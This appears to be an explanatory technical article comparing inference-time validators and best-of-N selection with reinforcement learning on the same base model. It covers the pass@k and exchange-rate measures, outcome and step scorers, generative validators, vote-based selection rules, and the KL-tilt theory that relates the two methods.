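# Validators at inference time compared with reinforcement learning on the same model

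## What is a validator baseline, and what does it tell us about reinforcement learning?

A language model that answers correctly some of the time can become more reliable in two ways, both of which need feedback that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the feedback during training to change the model's weights. A validator is a separate model or program that provides the feedback at inference time, by scoring, accepting, rejecting or criticising one or more answers that the model writes. The validator baseline is the accuracy that the model reaches with a validator's help and no change to its own weights. Researchers use this baseline to find out what RL has added, because the RL-trained model has learned from feedback on many thousands of answers, while the original model has had none of that feedback.

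### The policy, the outcome signal and the training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model with fixed weights defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. In RL, this distribution is called the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) matches other RL terms to text generation: the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and a trajectory is the finished answer. Here, the base model is the policy just before the RL in question begins, regardless of any earlier training.

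Much of the research relies on an outcome signal, which is feedback on the final result and not on the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two typical cases. For a sum with a known answer, a few lines of code extract the final number from the response and give a reward of 1 if it matches the key. For a programming task, the check runs the submitted function against unit tests and gives 1 if all of them pass, though some set-ups give partial credit. Where quality is a matter of taste, no such program exists, so a trained model has to supply the score.

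During training, the policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the check scores them. An update to the weights then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose the policy writes ten answers and three are correct. The average reward is 0.3, so the difference from the average is +0.7 for each correct answer and −0.3 for each wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.46, and uses the result to set the direction and strength of the update. The slightly changed policy then writes new groups, and the cycle repeats. Many runs also subtract a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has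 moved from another.

If all ten answers are right, or all ten are wrong, every answer's score equals the average and the question gives no learning signal. Lambert reports that many developers therefore filter their training problems beforehand, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. RL thus depends on correct answers that the policy already produces sometimes. A validator that picks among answers depends on them too, which makes it natural to compare the two methods.

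### Using feedback while the policy stays as it is

A feedback model can do three jobs while the policy's weights stay frozen. Researchers have mostly studied the first, picking, in which the policy writes N answers, the validator scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as inference rather than training, but as a close relative of RL, because it also searches over possible answers and keeps those with high reward. A feedback model can also criticise an answer in writing so that the policy can revise it, or write the answer itself, without using the policy.

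Anyone who has a strong validator can also have it do the task itself. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, choose among 32 attempts by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B at each of 100 command-line tasks. The chosen attempts succeeded on 64.6% of the tasks. When GLM-5.2 did the tasks itself, with one attempt each, it succeeded on 72.8%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025) calls these uses "training-free", meaning only that the policy isn't trained. The validator may be a fixed rule, a compiler, or a language model trained for the task, for example on pairs of answers that people had ranked. It may also be a general model used off the shelf. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), a study of image generators, scores each image by the probability that a vision-language model answers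 "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Any account of costs should include training the validator, unless the RL run needed the same validator as its source of reward.

Validators and reinforcement learning commonly share a scoring function, since the one that supplies rewards in training can usually also rank finished answers. *CellFluxRL* (2026), a study of simulated cell images, uses its rewards for both purposes.

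### What the baseline controls for

Reports of RL results often compare one answer from the trained model with one answer from the base model. The difference combines the value of having the feedback with the value of building it into the weights. Best-of-N sampling from the base model, using the same feedback to choose among the N answers, separates these two effects reasonably well.

If one answer from the RL-trained model is only as good as best-of-N, RL has moved computation from inference to training. This can still save a lot of processor time overall. In Bhatnagar's measurements, one image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, with or without RL, while best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt. At those speeds, the time saved at inference makes up for every 1,000 processor-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. But matching best-of-N gives no reason to think that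 the trained model can do anything the base model could not. If RL does better than best-of-N, it has added something that selection did not reach at that N with that validator.

Best-of-N can fall short either because none of the N answers was correct or because the validator failed to pick one that was. The second kind of failure is little evidence about what RL did to the policy. To tell the two apart, researchers also calculate the score of a perfect validator, which would pick a correct answer whenever the policy produced one. They can do this on a benchmark, where the answers are known, but mostly not in ordinary use, where they aren't. The main exception is programming tasks that come with a full set of tests. The perfect validator's score measures how often the base model's samples include a correct answer, and a practical validator's score measures how often a user could have received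 one. In theory, best-of-N and RL with a KL penalty are also closely related, because both reweight the answers that the base model already gives.

### Four measures and a small example

If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the chance that four independent attempts are all wrong is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 76%. The chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is called pass@k, so this model's pass@1 is 30% and its pass@4 is about 76%. Pass@4 is also the score of best-of-4 with a perfect validator.

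Now put an imperfect validator in place of the perfect one, and suppose that best-of-4 then gives a correct answer 55% of the time. The gap recovered expresses how much of the possible improvement the validator delivered:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the validator − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1) = (55 − 30) / (76 − 30) ≈ 54%

A validator that picks at random recovers nothing, and one that prefers wrong answers has a negative score.

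Bhatnagar defines the exchange rate as the smallest N at which best-of-N from the base model is at least as accurate as one answer from the RL-trained model. Suppose RL raises the model in the example from 30% to 55%. With a perfect validator, two samples give 51% and three give 66%, so the exchange rate is 3. With the imperfect validator it is 4, provided that three samples give less than 55%. If RL raised accuracy to 80% instead, a perfect validator would need five samples, and the imperfect one's mistakes might keep it below 80% at any N. The exchange rate therefore depends on the validator and the set of questions.

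The calculation 1 − 0.7⁴ also requires every question to be equally hard, which is not true of real benchmarks. A model that always solves three questions in ten and never solves the other seven also has a pass@1 of 30%, but its pass@4 is still 30%. Researchers therefore measure pass@k directly. They draw n answers per question, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all subsets of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. This share is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average it over the questions.

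The command-line tasks of Suvarna and colleagues show the measures at work. All rows use the same 32 attempts per task by Qwen3.5-9B.

| What picks the attempt | Tasks solved (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (pass@1) | 42.0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B as its own validator | 54.2 | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 53% |
| Perfect validator (pass@32) | 85.0 | 100% |

After 32 attempts, 15% of the tasks were still unsolved, though practically all would have been solved if each task had had the same 42% chance of success per attempt. A validator that only picks among attempts could not have helped with the unsolved tasks. On the rest, success depended heavily on which model did the picking.

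### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both sides of the comparison must start from the same model. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by using public pairs of checkpoints saved before and after RL. Sampling settings also need care, because the setting that gives the best single answer may not give the best pool of sixteen answers. Bhatnagar used a separate set of prompts to tune the base model's guidance scale for best-of-16. The guidance scale controls how strictly an image generator follows its prompt.

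The validator and the RL training should also use the same feedback, but studies are less strict about this. The RL image model in Bhatnagar's study was trained on feedback from GenEval, an automatic check built on an object detector. On the 258 test prompts whose objects this detector can recognize, a single image was correct 27.2% of the time for the base model and 54.6% for the RL model. Choosing the best of 16 base-model images with the GenEval reward reached 43.2%, so RL was 11 points ahead in the strictly matched comparison. With the same images to choose from, an off-the-shelf vision-language model reached 46.0%, and PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer, reached 31.7%. Because the choice of validator changed the result by over 14 points, it is risky to read too much into a baseline that relies on a single weak one.

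A result also means little without its inference budget, because a different budget can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues tried 24 sampling settings on a 7-billion-parameter model and its RL-trained counterpart, giving both the same number of attempts at a set of mathematics problems and scoring them by pass@k. The base model was behind in every setting with up to four attempts, but level or ahead in 13 of the 24 with sixteen. The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends matched sampling budgets, a curve of accuracy against k, and at least three random seeds. An exchange rate compares N answers with one, so it doesn't meet a literal requirement for matched budgets. It still avoids the paper's main objection, which is to unequal budgets that go unreported, because it reports the inequality as its result.

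The last condition is that the validator should not also judge final quality. Best-of-N returns the answer that the validator scored highest, so a wrong answer that gets through tends to contain an error that the validator misses. A judge of the same kind will miss it too. Bhatnagar tested this on 398 prompts, comparing the image chosen by best-of-16 with one RL image for each. Human labellers put best-of-16 behind RL by 5.5 points. An automatic judge of the same type as the validator, but from a different model family, put best-of-16 ahead by 0.5 points, because the judge passed 35% of the wrong best-of-16 images and only 19% of the wrong RL images. A detector-based judge, similar to the reward that RL had optimised, erred the other way and put best-of-16 behind by 10.8 points. It recognised 90% of the correct RL images but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 images.

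So the choice of judge alone can turn a clear win for RL into a tie. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RL reward checks, reports a similar problem outside images, where the same training method gets different scores in papers that use different graders. Bhatnagar advises using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the validator, or having people check the answers that the validator selected. Checking randomly drawn answers is not enough, because a judge can be accurate on those and still miss the errors that survive selection.

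## How does a validator turn several attempts into one answer?

Best-of-N needs a validator to judge the attempts and a selection rule to turn its judgements into one answer, and researchers have varied both. In *Search, Verify and Feedback*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort validators by source (a program or a model), by how much text each judgement covers (a token, a reasoning step or the whole answer), and by output (a yes or no, a number, a ranking or a written comment).

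### Exact checkers

An exact checker is a program that applies fixed rules. The unit tests and answer matching that supply an outcome signal in RL are exact checkers. So is a proof checker, such as the one in the Lean proof language, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before. An answer matcher has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, so tools such as Math-Verify parse the answer and test whether it is algebraically equivalent to the reference. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used Math-Verify for grading.

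An answer matcher can't help with a new question because it needs the answer key. People can often write tests or a formal statement without knowing the solution, so tests and proof checkers can still be used.

Programs can sometimes check single steps as well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a check for each basic operation from its declared input and output types. These checks need no labelled examples, but a step can have the right types and still be wrong. Guan and colleagues describe program-based validators as consistent and easy to interpret, but inflexible in complex settings. Most questions in ordinary language need a model as the validator.

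### Scorers trained on right and wrong solutions

An outcome scorer, usually called an outcome reward model in papers, takes a question and a complete solution and returns one number, the estimated probability that the final answer is correct. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding an output that produces a number instead of the next word. In the standard training method, described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), they sample solutions to questions with known answers, label each solution by whether its answer matches the known one, and train the scorer to predict the label. After training, the scorer works without the known answers.

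Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI established this approach in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a GPT-3 model on the set's written solutions, had it write 100 new solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and labeled each one right or wrong. They then trained a second model, usually of the same size, to predict the labels. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one that the second model scored highest.

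The first model was trained for only two passes through the data. Longer training kept raising the accuracy of a single answer, but it also made the model overconfident and its solutions less varied, which lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts. The less-trained model was therefore better for best-of-100.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model and its validator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had trained on the same problems and gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to making the model about 30 times larger. On small training sets, the validator brought no benefit. Judged by parameter count, writing 100 solutions with the small model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as writing one with the large model, not counting the validator. The experiment compared the validator with supervised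 training on written solutions, so it is not direct evidence about RL.

Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter model wrote more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the validator rates highly, which a larger search is more likely to turn up. They also varied the sizes of the two models separately and found that a large policy with a small validator did much better than the reverse. They suspect that the validator often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning.

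The labels may have contributed to this. A solution is labeled correct if it reaches the right number, even by faulty reasoning, and the label on a wrong solution doesn't show where the error is.

### Scoring each step

A step scorer, or process reward model, takes the question and the solution up to a given step and returns the probability that this step is correct. To rank whole solutions, the system has to combine the step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is right if the steps' errors are independent. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one drops to 0.10, the product is 0.08. Multiplication slightly penalises long solutions. Taking the lowest step score instead avoids this, but the choice made little difference, as all the variants tested in the paper scored between 77.4%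 and 78.2%.

Their study used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K, and a policy fine-tuned from GPT-4 and then left unchanged. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in most solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mainly showed the labellers wrong solutions that their current scorer rated highly. The policy then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the step scorer chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome scorer did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step scorer's lead over both widened as the number of solutions grew.

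Lightman and colleagues note that this large comparison was flawed because the two scorers had trained on different solutions, and the outcome scorer's set was ten times larger. So they ran a smaller experiment in which the large step scorer replaced the human labellers and both kinds of scorer trained on identical solutions. Step labels gave better results at every training set size. Part of the gap came from solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. When the outcome labels counted these solutions as wrong, the outcome scorer improved noticeably but still did worse than the step scorer.

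Outcome scorers looked weaker in a test on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. With 100 solutions per question, the step scorer reached 72.9%, the outcome scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome scorer's overall lead over voting came entirely from the AMC mathematics competitions, where it led 49.1% to 32.8%. It scored below voting on calculus, chemistry and physics, while the step scorer beat voting in all four subjects.

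Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have since mostly looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common one. The policy generates many continuations from each partial solution, and the share that end in the right answer becomes the label for the latest step. This label measures how likely the policy is to finish correctly from that point, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is valid, since the policy can make a mistake and later recover from it.

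Step scorers also generalise poorly. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing scorers typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, where they do worse than a general language model prompted to criticise each step. Scorers also have trouble when the policy changes, because the new solutions differ from those they were trained on. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) notes that training a new scorer for every policy would solve this but require too much computation.

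### Validators that write out a check

The scorers described so far return only a number. A generative validator first writes an assessment of the solution and then gives a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes one called GenRM. It reads the question and the solution, works through the steps in writing and then answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". Since one written check may contain errors, GenRM normally writes 32 and averages their scores.

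To get examples of good checks for training the validator, the researchers gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, each solution together with a reference solution that reached the right answer. They asked it for a step-by-step assessment of each solution and kept the assessments whose verdict was correct. The trained validator doesn't see a reference solution.

An example from the GenRM paper shows what a validator gains by writing out its reasoning. A man cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month, plus two other services that normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. The correct saving is $34. One solution used $10 as the price of both services together, so it priced the bundle at $8 and got $42. An outcome scorer gave this solution 0.999, while GenRM found the error and gave it 0.0015.

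In the best-known result, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% with a single answer to 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter GenRM picked from several of its answers. This gain reflects the combined effect of many attempts and a validator, so it can't be credited to written checks alone.

Comparing GenRM with an outcome scorer that chooses from the same solutions better shows what the written check adds. Zhang and colleagues tested both on mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, using validators trained only on grade-school problems. In abstract algebra, a single answer was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the outcome scorer's choice and 53.5% for GenRM's. In high-school mathematics, the figures were 52.2%, 74.8% and 76.1%. The outcome scorer, which writes no check, achieved most of the gain in both subjects. GenRM's advantage was larger on MATH, where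 it needed only about 5 solutions to match the outcome scorer with 32.

Training also mattered. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was prompted to write 32 checks but not trained as a validator, performed worse than the smaller validators that Zhang and colleagues trained.

### What later work has changed

Work from 2025 looked harder at the price. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure cost in units of one written solution. If the policy writes S solutions, the validator writes V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total is

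cost = S × (1 + λV)

Singhi and colleagues set λ at 2 because their fine-tuned validator could generate up to twice as much text as the policy. Generating a solution and checking it 32 times takes 65 units of computation, so four checked solutions take as much as 260 unchecked ones. Earlier comparisons had given GenRM and majority voting the same number of solutions, which made GenRM look four times as efficient. When Singhi and colleagues compared the two methods by computation, on 128 MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B, GenRM needed 8 times as much as voting to reach the same accuracy and 128 times as much to beat the best voting result by 3.8%.

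Written checks were still useful because GenRM kept improving after voting levelled off at around 128 solutions. Its relative gain reached 30% on the hardest problems. Singhi and colleagues found that, with a large compute budget, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution.

Montgomery and colleagues returned to the design that uses less compute. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer that reads a solution once and returns a number, and applied it to solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute used to generate them. Having Heimdall, a generative validator, write one check of each solution added more than 150%. Combined with voting, the small scorer beat Heimdall at every compute budget up to the amount needed to generate about 35 unchecked solutions. Above that, written checks could do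 better.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that best-of-N improves when a general model uses a finer scoring scale, repeats its evaluation and judges each criterion separately. It applies this to long agent runs as well as single answers. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) describes one way to get finer scores, which is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model prints "8" but gave 60% to "8" and 40% to "9", the attempt scores 8.4, which ranks it above an attempt where the model was sure of 8. The same paper covers methods that score all candidates together, and audits which found that model judges can agree well with each other and still react strongly to the order and format of the answers. A validator that compares candidates side by side should therefore do so in more than one order.

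### From scores to one answer

The simplest rule is to return the answer from the highest-scoring attempt. A majority vote ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer, so it needs no validator. A weighted vote groups the attempts by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) described an early system of this kind, which also varied the prompts to make the attempts differ more.

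Suppose a policy makes five attempts at the cable problem and a validator gives them these invented scores:

| Attempt | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | $42 | 0.95 |
| 3 | $34 | 0.70 |
| 4 | $30 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $34 | 0.60 |

Attempt 2 has the highest score, so choosing the highest-scoring attempt returns $42, which was calculated without accounting for the word "each". In a majority vote, $30 and $34 tie with two votes apiece. If the system breaks ties by choosing the answer that came up first, it returns $30, which leaves out the discount. The weighted vote returns the correct answer, $34, because its total is 1.30, compared with 0.95 for $42 and 0.55 for $30.

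The weighted vote isn't always the best rule. If most attempts had shared a mistake and only attempt 2 had been correct, choosing the attempt with the highest score would have been the only rule that gave the right answer. A weighted vote is also nearly the same as a plain one when the validator scores every attempt between 0.9 and 1.

A related rule, pessimistic verification, takes the average score of each group and subtracts a penalty for having few members:

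value of an answer = average score − α × ln N / (number of attempts with that answer + 1)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Montgomery and colleagues use 0.5, which in the example gives $42 a score of 0.55 and $34 a score of 0.38, so $42, the lone confident mistake, still wins. $34 would win only if α were above about 1.1.

The two combined rules have done well on real questions. Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 solutions for each question from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They used the same small scorer throughout.

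| Selection rule | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Highest score | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Weighted vote | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 69.1 | 65.6 |

On AIME, choosing the answer with the highest validator score was almost 6 points worse than counting votes without the validator. The same validator became useful when its scores were combined with the votes, which could outweigh its isolated mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues had found a similar benefit from counting votes only among the top-ranked solutions. Using the top 3 to 5 worked best with 100 solutions, and using about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. With Lightman and colleagues' much stronger validator, which scores each step, weighting the votes brought no noticeable gain over choosing the highest-scoring solution.

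Whether a validator chooses better than majority voting depends largely on whether most attempts are already correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two methods on questions for which 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, when right answers were in the majority, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the paper's validator only 92.7%. When right answers were in the minority, voting was correct 19.3% of the time. The validator did better on those questions, but over all the questions it was only about one percentage point ahead. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the validator made few mistakes in either case and cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%.

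Voting also requires final answers that software can compare for a match. Two essays or two programs are rarely identical, so for such tasks, choosing the attempt with the highest score is usually the only one of these rules that applies.

### Sampling until an answer passes

All the rules above fix the number of attempts in advance. A system can also draw one answer, score it, return it if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise draw again. With a perfect validator and a policy that is right 30% of the time, this takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts on average. Easy questions need fewer attempts, which leaves more compute for hard ones.

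The loop would run forever on a question that the policy can't solve, so a practical system limits the number of attempts and returns the highest-scoring one if none reaches the threshold. The threshold also makes the order of the attempts matter. In the cable example, a threshold of 0.9 would end the search at attempt 2 and return $42, before the model made the two attempts that agree on $34. *Inverse Reasoning Models* compares a threshold with a rule that stops once one answer has a large enough lead in the vote. The voting rule needs several attempts even on easy questions, but no single score can end the search.

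### Search guided by step scores

A step scorer can be used to choose among partial solutions before any answer is complete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) describes a beam search in which the policy writes N candidates for the next step, the scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best M. The policy then writes N new candidates in total from those M, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. With N = 16 and M = 4, each partial solution that is kept gets four continuations per round. A weighted vote over the finished solutions selects the answer.

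Before rating a step, lookahead search has the policy write up to k further steps, always taking the most likely next token. It then uses the score at the end of this preview as the step's rating. *LATTS* (2025) notes that setting k to zero gives ordinary beam search. The preview may make the ratings more accurate, but the policy has to write extra text that the system throws away.

Step-guided search can bring large gains. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), it brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model close to the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics sets. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) estimates that for ten-step solutions, a tree search needs about 5.5 times as much scoring as best-of-N, though this is still little computation compared with generating the solutions. The estimate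 assumes that the policy reprocesses the whole text for every new token. Practical systems store the intermediate results, which reduces the computation needed for generation and makes the validator's share of the total larger.

Early pruning is risky because a poor score at step two removes every solution that would have built on that step. The legal study offers some evidence that splitting the search into more independent trees helps. With 16 samples for each question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 55.6% with two trees, 59.5% with four and 61.8% with eight. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) explains why a wider search can make results worse. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate, and beam search selects by score at every step, while best-of-N does so only once.

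Guided search can also exceed pass@N, the ceiling for best-of-N, because a step scorer steers the model as it writes and can lead it to a correct solution that N independent attempts would probably have missed. An RL-trained model that beats best-of-N on a benchmark may therefore still not beat the same base model with a good step scorer guiding the search.

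## Is picking the best of N samples the same as reinforcement learning in theory?

For a single prompt, the two methods are nearly the same if RL includes a KL penalty and training reaches the optimum. Both start from the base model's distribution over answers and shift probability towards higher-scoring answers. They differ in how much the size of a score matters, and they differ more when one set of weights has to serve many prompts.

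### The policy that RL aims for

RL with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. For each prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

RL probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of base probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the resulting distribution as a tilt of the base model towards high-reward responses.

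Substituting the formula into the objective shows why this policy is the best. The objective becomes β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the chosen policy from the tilted one. The first term does not depend on the chosen policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the tilted policy maximizes the objective.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, with the KL penalty, the ideal policy can give exactly the answers that the base model can give, and each answer's probability can change only by a limited factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. Neither property holds without the penalty, because the best policy could then give the top-scoring answer every time.

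### The policy that best-of-N produces

The answers that best-of-N returns also follow a probability distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive it by counting. Let F be the chance that one answer from the base model scores no higher than a given answer, and let G be the chance that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher with probability F^N, and all score strictly lower with probability G^N. If no two answers share a score, then

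best-of-N probability of the answer = F^N − G^N

Here are both formulas applied to an invented prompt with three possible answers.

| Answer | Score | Base model (%) | Ideal RL, β = 0.5 (%) | Best-of-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 30.0 | 29.2 | 38.7 |
| C | 1 | 20.0 | 52.9 | 48.8 |

The two results are similar but not equal, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while RL also uses their size. If C's score rose from 1 to 10, the best-of-3 distribution would not change, since C already had the highest score, but ideal RL would give C more than 99.99% of the probability.

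For long answers, any particular text is so unlikely that the scores are practically continuous. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the formula for this case:

best-of-N probability density = N × Q^(N−1) × base probability density

Q is the share of base-model answers that score no higher than a given answer. With N = 16, best-of-N makes an answer at the top 16 times as likely as it was under the base model, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median about 1/2,000 as likely. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N and reinforcement learning both multiply the base model by a non-decreasing function of the score. So neither method changes the relative probabilities of answers with the same score, as long as best-of-N breaks ties at random.

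A validator can approximate the optimal RL policy through soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / β). As N grows, the distribution of the chosen answer approaches that policy, though a small β can make the required N enormous. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds how far soft and ordinary best-of-N move from the base model and how far they fall short of the optimal policy.

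### Win rate and distance from the base model

When a best-of-N answer is compared with one fresh answer from the base model, there are N + 1 independent draws. With continuous scores, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh answer wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The best-of-N answer wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 94% for N = 16.

The KL divergence is the average of log(N × Q^(N−1)) over the answers that best-of-N returns. The highest of N random percentiles has an average logarithm of −1/N, so

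KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16, the divergence is 1.84 nats. Increasing N to 1,000 raises the win rate to 99.9% and the divergence to 5.91 nats, so taking far more samples moves the policy only moderately further.

Gui and colleagues found that the policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence is an RL solution in which each answer's reward is its percentile Q. At the same divergence, best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of that optimum for every N. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and their formulas give about 67.6% for the optimum.

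This result is strong, but its goal is narrow. A win rate measures only how often an answer is better according to the score, not by how much. A low KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. In experiments, Gui and colleagues saw large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

Other theorems compare best-of-N with the ordinary RL solution, using the raw reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites proofs that the two policies are asymptotically close when rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) connects the two policies for long answers in which each token depends on earlier ones. Its result concerns the divergence per token as answers grow longer and N grows exponentially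 with their length, which is far from the setting of picking the best of 16 answers to a homework problem.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is in general only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula gives 5.91 nats at N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N.

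The formula fails here because the N samples repeat each other. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 16 and a most likely answer with probability one in a million, this bound is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore safe for long, varied texts with distinct scores. It can be badly wrong for short answers, or when many answers get the same score, as they do with an outcome signal.

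### When an answer is only right or wrong

Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the base model is correct. The RL formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β).

If a model is right 20% of the time, best-of-8 with a perfect validator succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. This raises the odds of a correct answer from 0.25 to 4.96, a factor of 19.8. Ideal RL raises the odds by the same factor when β is about 0.33.

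At that β, the two policies are identical on this question because they give correct answers the same total probability, and neither changes the proportions among the correct answers or among the wrong ones. Both have a divergence of 0.92 nats from the base model, while the formula for continuous scores gives 1.20. The divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, for any N.

The match doesn't hold for other questions, because N and β normally stay fixed across a benchmark. The table below keeps N at 8 and RL's factor at 19.8.

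| Base model (%) | Best-of-8, perfect validator (%) | Ideal RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 33.7 | 51.1 |
| 20 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| 50 | 99.6 | 95.2 |

Best-of-8 can make a rare answer at most 8 times as likely, while RL at this β can make it up to 19.8 times as likely. RL therefore does better on hard questions and best-of-8 on easy ones. Even with a perfect validator and perfect training, the number of samples needed to match a given amount of RL depends on how difficult the questions are.

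### Where the equivalence ends

The RL formula treats each prompt as a separate problem with known rewards. A real training run has rewards only for its training prompts, and it changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. On a new question, the RL-trained policy depends on what it learned from other prompts. A validator judges the actual answers to the new question, but its judgements must be accurate for those answers. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point, that either the policy or the validator must generalise to the test problems.

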